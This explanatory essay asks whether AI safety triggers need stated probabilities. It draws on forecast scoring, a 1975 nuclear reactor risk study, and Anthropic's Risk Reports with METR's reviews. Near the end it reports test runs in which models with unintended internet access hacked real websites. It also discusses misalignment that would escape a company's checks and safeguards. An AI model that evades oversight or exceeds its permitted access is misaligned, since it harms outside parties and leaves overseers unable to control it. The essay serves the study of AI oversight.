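Developers will sometimes put a trigger in the wrong place because they have misread a test or misjudged how a capability leads to harm. Critics say nobody can correct such a mistake if the developer hasn't stated the judgment behind the trigger. To correct it, someone needs a record of what the developer believed, evidence that could prove the belief wrong, and enough authority to get the trigger changed.

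A written assumption, like a published probability, provides a record that can be checked. If a developer writes that novices can't grow a virus without an expert in the room, a laboratory trial could prove that wrong. The critics therefore have to show that numbers would help people find errors they would miss with written assumptions.

Neither will lead to a correction unless somebody has to respond when the claim fails. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, discuss AI systems that assess people for jobs or medical care. They want institutions to specify how they will respond if the evidence doesn't support a claim, such as by limiting the system's use, collecting more evidence or reconsidering past decisions. A safety framework could likewise specify what happens if a trigger turns out to be too high.

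### Scoring a forecast

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of *f*, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)².

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts. Suppose two experts had made forecasts before the laboratory trial in which 153 novices attempted the steps of building a virus. Each estimated the chance that novices with AI would finish the core tasks more often than novices without it. In fact they finished slightly less often, so *o* is 0:

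80% forecast: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

30% forecast: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

One result might be luck, but averages over dozens of questions would show whose judgment to trust. Nobody could score an expert who said only that AI "might help significantly", because people could argue afterwards about what that meant.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *f*, the score they should expect is

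*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster can't change the last term. The other term, (*f* − *p*)², is the penalty for stating a number different from their belief, so they do best by stating exactly what they believe.

The same penalty applies to vague wording. US intelligence analysts use a scale of seven phrases, on which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. If an analyst believes the probability is 6% and a reader takes the phrase to mean 12.5%, the middle of the range, the reader's expected score is worse by 0.065², or about 0.004.

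Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested how much such rounding matters. They took 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics, rounded them to categories like those analysts use, and scored them again. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. With seven categories, the loss was small for typical forecasters but larger for the best ones, and it grew with coarser scales. The result didn't depend on extreme probabilities or on questions about the near future. The exact numbers contained information that words would have lost.

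### Why only the steps can be scored

The tournament had hundreds of questions with known answers, but we may never learn whether a forecast of a rare catastrophe was right. Suppose one developer puts the yearly risk at one in 1,000 and another puts it at one in 100,000. Ten years without a catastrophe would be only about 1% more likely under the lower estimate than under the higher one. It would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower estimate by 20 to one.

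The Brier score also barely penalizes understating a tiny probability. A developer that believes the risk is one in 1,000 and reports one in 100,000 worsens its expected score by less than one part in a million. That would not deter a developer that could save $10 million in safeguards by reporting the lower figure. Phrases are even less useful for risks this small, because the lowest category on the intelligence scale covers 1% to 5%, and the break-even probability of one in 9,000 in the earlier example falls below it.

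Developers can score forecasts about the steps in a risk model instead. Besides running trials with novices, they can hire testers to attack the safeguards and count how many get through. If a developer predicted that 1% of testers would succeed and 10% did, its estimate of the yearly risk would be ten times too low, assuming real attackers were as skilled as the testers. The developer could learn this without waiting for a real attack, but it would still have little evidence about how many groups attempt one. Good forecasts of the known steps also can't reveal a route that the risk model leaves out.

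### What biosecurity experts expected

In its 2025 study of AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for both kinds of forecast. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI models. Individual answers varied widely, and no one can yet say whose were most accurate.

Around the start of 2025, specialists in the study also forecast when AI would match a team of top virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this after 2030. Later tests by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, indicated that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, at least five years earlier than most of the specialists had expected.

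A written prediction with a date would have exposed that mistake just as well as a probability. The numbers were more useful for working out its consequences, because the specialists had already estimated how much the capabilities would increase the risk. Readers had reason to raise the estimate from 0.3% towards 1.5%, but not all the way, because the higher figure assumed other capabilities too. The specialists also estimated that the risk would fall to 0.4% if companies had to screen orders for synthetic DNA and the AI models were closed and had strong safeguards, which would remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points added by AI.

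The episode also gives some support to the case for triggers. A developer that had promised safeguards once a model matched the virologists would have needed those safeguards by April 2025, even if it had forecast the wrong date. The mistake raises doubts about the specialists' other estimates, but as biology experts, they may know more about how attacks could succeed than about the speed of AI progress.

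### How US regulators corrected a nuclear risk estimate

Nuclear power has a much longer history of published risk estimates. In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, by a team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team traced the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core, estimated the chance of each failure, and combined these estimates to put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. According to the study's summary, the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people was roughly one in a million a year, about the same as the chance that a meteor would.

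After complaints from scientists and Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. The group couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it was certain that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It also found the study hard to follow and said the summary described it poorly. Yet the group considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable.

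The Lewis group could challenge the range of uncertainty because the study had published one. But the group had no better figure, and the misleading comparison with meteors had been circulating for three years.

The study's account of how accidents happen proved more useful than its estimate of their overall probability. Regulators had concentrated on a sudden break in a large pipe, which their engineering rules required plants to withstand. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and operator mistakes contributed more to the risk. The Lewis group complained that the NRC's priorities still didn't reflect this.

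On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted. The engineering rules contained a mistaken judgment about which accidents deserved the most attention. A risk model published more than three years earlier had exposed the mistake, but regulators had not done enough to correct it, although they had the authority.

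The accident was weaker evidence about the study's overall figure. By then, American commercial reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 400 to 500 years. If the chance of a meltdown was one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of having one in that time was only about 2%. This suggests the estimate was too low, but we can't tell from a single accident by how much.

Official inquiries into the accident recommended greater use of risk studies, and the NRC gradually adopted them. In 1986 it set numeric safety goals. In 1995 it decided to use risk studies wherever the methods and data were good enough, while keeping its fixed engineering rules and its requirement for several layers of protection. Plant operators can now use a risk study to argue that a rule adds little safety, but they must still show that enough layers and safety margins would remain without it.

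### What Anthropic publishes about its risks

In AI, the nearest equivalent to these studies is the Risk Report that Anthropic must publish every three to six months under its own policy. Anthropic has to describe how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, what its tests found and which safeguards it uses. It must then assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Each report must also describe any notable departures from the safeguards in the previous report, so the company has to revisit its earlier claims. GovAI found in early 2026 that no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

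In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) says that the reports "quantify risk", but they rate it in words. In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". It used "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by AI models and for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. For new kinds of weapons, it used "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

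The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how Anthropic has since corrected its February rating for known weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. The roughly 50,000 people with access had around 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review.

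Anthropic later used another of its models to search the transcripts, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the other 62, along with a random sample of 30 from the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap led to harm. But it hadn't considered these platforms in its February report, so in August it raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

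The company had claimed that filters protected its most capable models, then discovered that for some users they didn't. It could make this correction without stating a probability, but a reader can't tell how much riskier "low" is than "very low".

The earlier formula for biological attacks shows what numbers could add. In that invented example, two groups attempt an attack each year and one in ten gets past the safeguards. If half the groups could get hired as contractors and use the model without filters, the share getting through would rise from 10% to 55%, and the extra yearly risk from one in 10,000 to about one in 1,800. If only one group in 50 could do this, the share would rise to 11.8%, and the risk would hardly change. Two people who disagreed about the new rating could see that they disagreed about how easily attackers could get those jobs.

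Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its risk rating for misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts on goals its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because it had become less certain. Anthropic also published a review of the assessment that it had Claude write. The review described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. If each of them had recorded a probability, readers could have seen how far apart their estimates were.

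### Who checks the reports

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy approve each Risk Report, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. The trust can request an outside review, but it had not done so for the August report. The policy requires an outside review only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its trigger for automated AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version of the report. If Anthropic wrongly decided that a model was below the trigger, the policy would not require the review most likely to find the mistake.

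METR has reviewed parts of both reports anyway. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the February report's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It found that the report's evidence didn't establish the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the models. METR considered the survey too small and its answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also pointed out that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

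These corrections didn't require a probability either, though METR did have access to unpublished Anthropic material. METR suggested a larger survey with more precise answer options, which would better measure how staff use AI without estimating the chance of catastrophe.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. People can therefore agree about the level of risk and still disagree about whether a model has crossed a trigger. That disagreement would be hard to notice if a company published only one of the two judgments.

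Reviewers' independence depends on the terms they work under. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. The company could veto the review or remove any part of it, though it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was removed. These terms were better because METR could tell readers if important evidence was missing.

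### Publishing evidence as well as conclusions

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies and outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so outsiders should instead develop specific hypotheses about the danger, look for ways to test them and publish what they find.

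Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn from one another's safety methods, whose details are hard to share privately with competitors. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from rapid AI development than the companies' employees do, could form their own views. The public could also judge the investigators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

This argument supports the critics' demand for openness more than their demand for a total risk estimate. Cotra thinks nobody can confidently put an upper limit on the risk of losing control of AI, even over the next few months, because progress might suddenly speed up. But good published evidence would let readers estimate the risk for themselves and make a developer's estimate easier to challenge.

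Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible. METR published its methods for investigating a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's models, but not its prompts or code. Commercial secrecy can keep much more out of a published report, as it did when METR assessed how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Open publication is also less suitable for evidence about biological weapons, because the details could help an attacker. In those cases, the public has to rely on reviewers who can see the evidence and are free to say whether it supports the company's conclusion.

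### Correcting a trigger without a probability

Defenders of triggers can point out that developers already correct them. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified its trigger for AI research after readers found it ambiguous. The phrase "doubling the rate of progress" could have meant that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive, and Anthropic explained that it meant the first. Readers could find the ambiguity because the trigger was public.

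A number can make a mistake easier to find even if it isn't a probability. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that some tests hadn't been designed to provide the sixfold safety margin that the policy required as models grew. The failure would have been much less clear if the policy had asked only for an "adequate" margin.

A more recent change is harder to judge. Anthropic's trigger for new chemical and biological weapons used to apply to models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. Since May 2026 it has applied to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, the company said in its August report that its models might give such attackers significant help but did not meet the new trigger. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger it was concerned about.

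Anyone can see that the wording changed, but the change could mean either that Anthropic learned significant help is less dangerous than it had thought or that it became willing to accept more danger. If it had derived the trigger from a stated limit on risk, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, it would have had to say whether its estimate or its limit had changed. It could also explain the change without numbers, but readers would then find it harder to tell whether the new limit was slightly higher or ten times as high.

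The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new trigger covers only one route to such weapons. He expects companies to rewrite a trigger if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous but hasn't technically crossed it. He thinks the companies have mostly made sensible decisions so far, but he still wants them to follow their triggers even when the result seems unnecessary. A company that makes exceptions whenever it feels confident will also make them when its confidence is mistaken.

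Defenders of triggers can also argue that a precise number discourages scrutiny. The *Reactor Safety Study* supports this argument, because its summary made the danger seem tiny and well understood. But critics were able to challenge the study's specific numbers, and the NRC eventually withdrew its support for those numbers. A developer can reduce false confidence by publishing a range and explaining what it leaves out, although the Lewis group's findings show that the range can be wrong too.

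### Which disagreements need numbers

A bad argument can often be spotted even when it states probabilities in words rather than numbers. In August, Anthropic called severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely" and argued that safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. thezvi objects that such misalignment would already have escaped the company's checks, so its safeguards would probably miss it too. He also points out that Anthropic had failed to notice more than 141,000 test runs in which its models had unintended access to the internet. In three incidents, the models hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

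With numbers, readers could see how much the objection matters. Suppose Anthropic meant that safeguards would prevent 60% of the harm, and thezvi thinks they would prevent only 10%. The share of harm remaining would a little more than double, from 40% to 90%. The meaning of "very unlikely" could matter more. On the intelligence analysts' scale it covers a fourfold range, from 5% to 20%, and Anthropic presumably means something much lower. A reader who accepted thezvi's objection would still need to know what Anthropic meant by "very unlikely" before deciding whether the total risk was acceptable.

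Reviewers can find an overlooked group of users, a miscounted survey answer or an ambiguous trigger without any probabilities, so developers can meet Barnett and Thiergart's central demand, that they publish and defend the assumptions behind their tests, through disclosure alone. Developers do need numbers to settle disagreements about how large a risk is, such as whether a trigger is too high given the cost of the safeguards, whether a revision allows more risk, or which of two weaknesses to fix first. They also need numbers to check whether their own forecasts are reliable. Most of these numbers describe single steps, such as how often testers get past a filter, and developers can compare them with later results.

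The evidence gives much less support to Collman and colleagues' demand for an estimate of total risk that includes unforeseen catastrophes. Even if companies published such estimates, there might be no evidence to show which was right. The estimates could still help a government decide whether to allow a dangerous project, by showing how much risk the company believed it was taking. A company that published an estimate of 5% and carried on would have to explain why that risk was acceptable, even if nobody could prove the estimate wrong.
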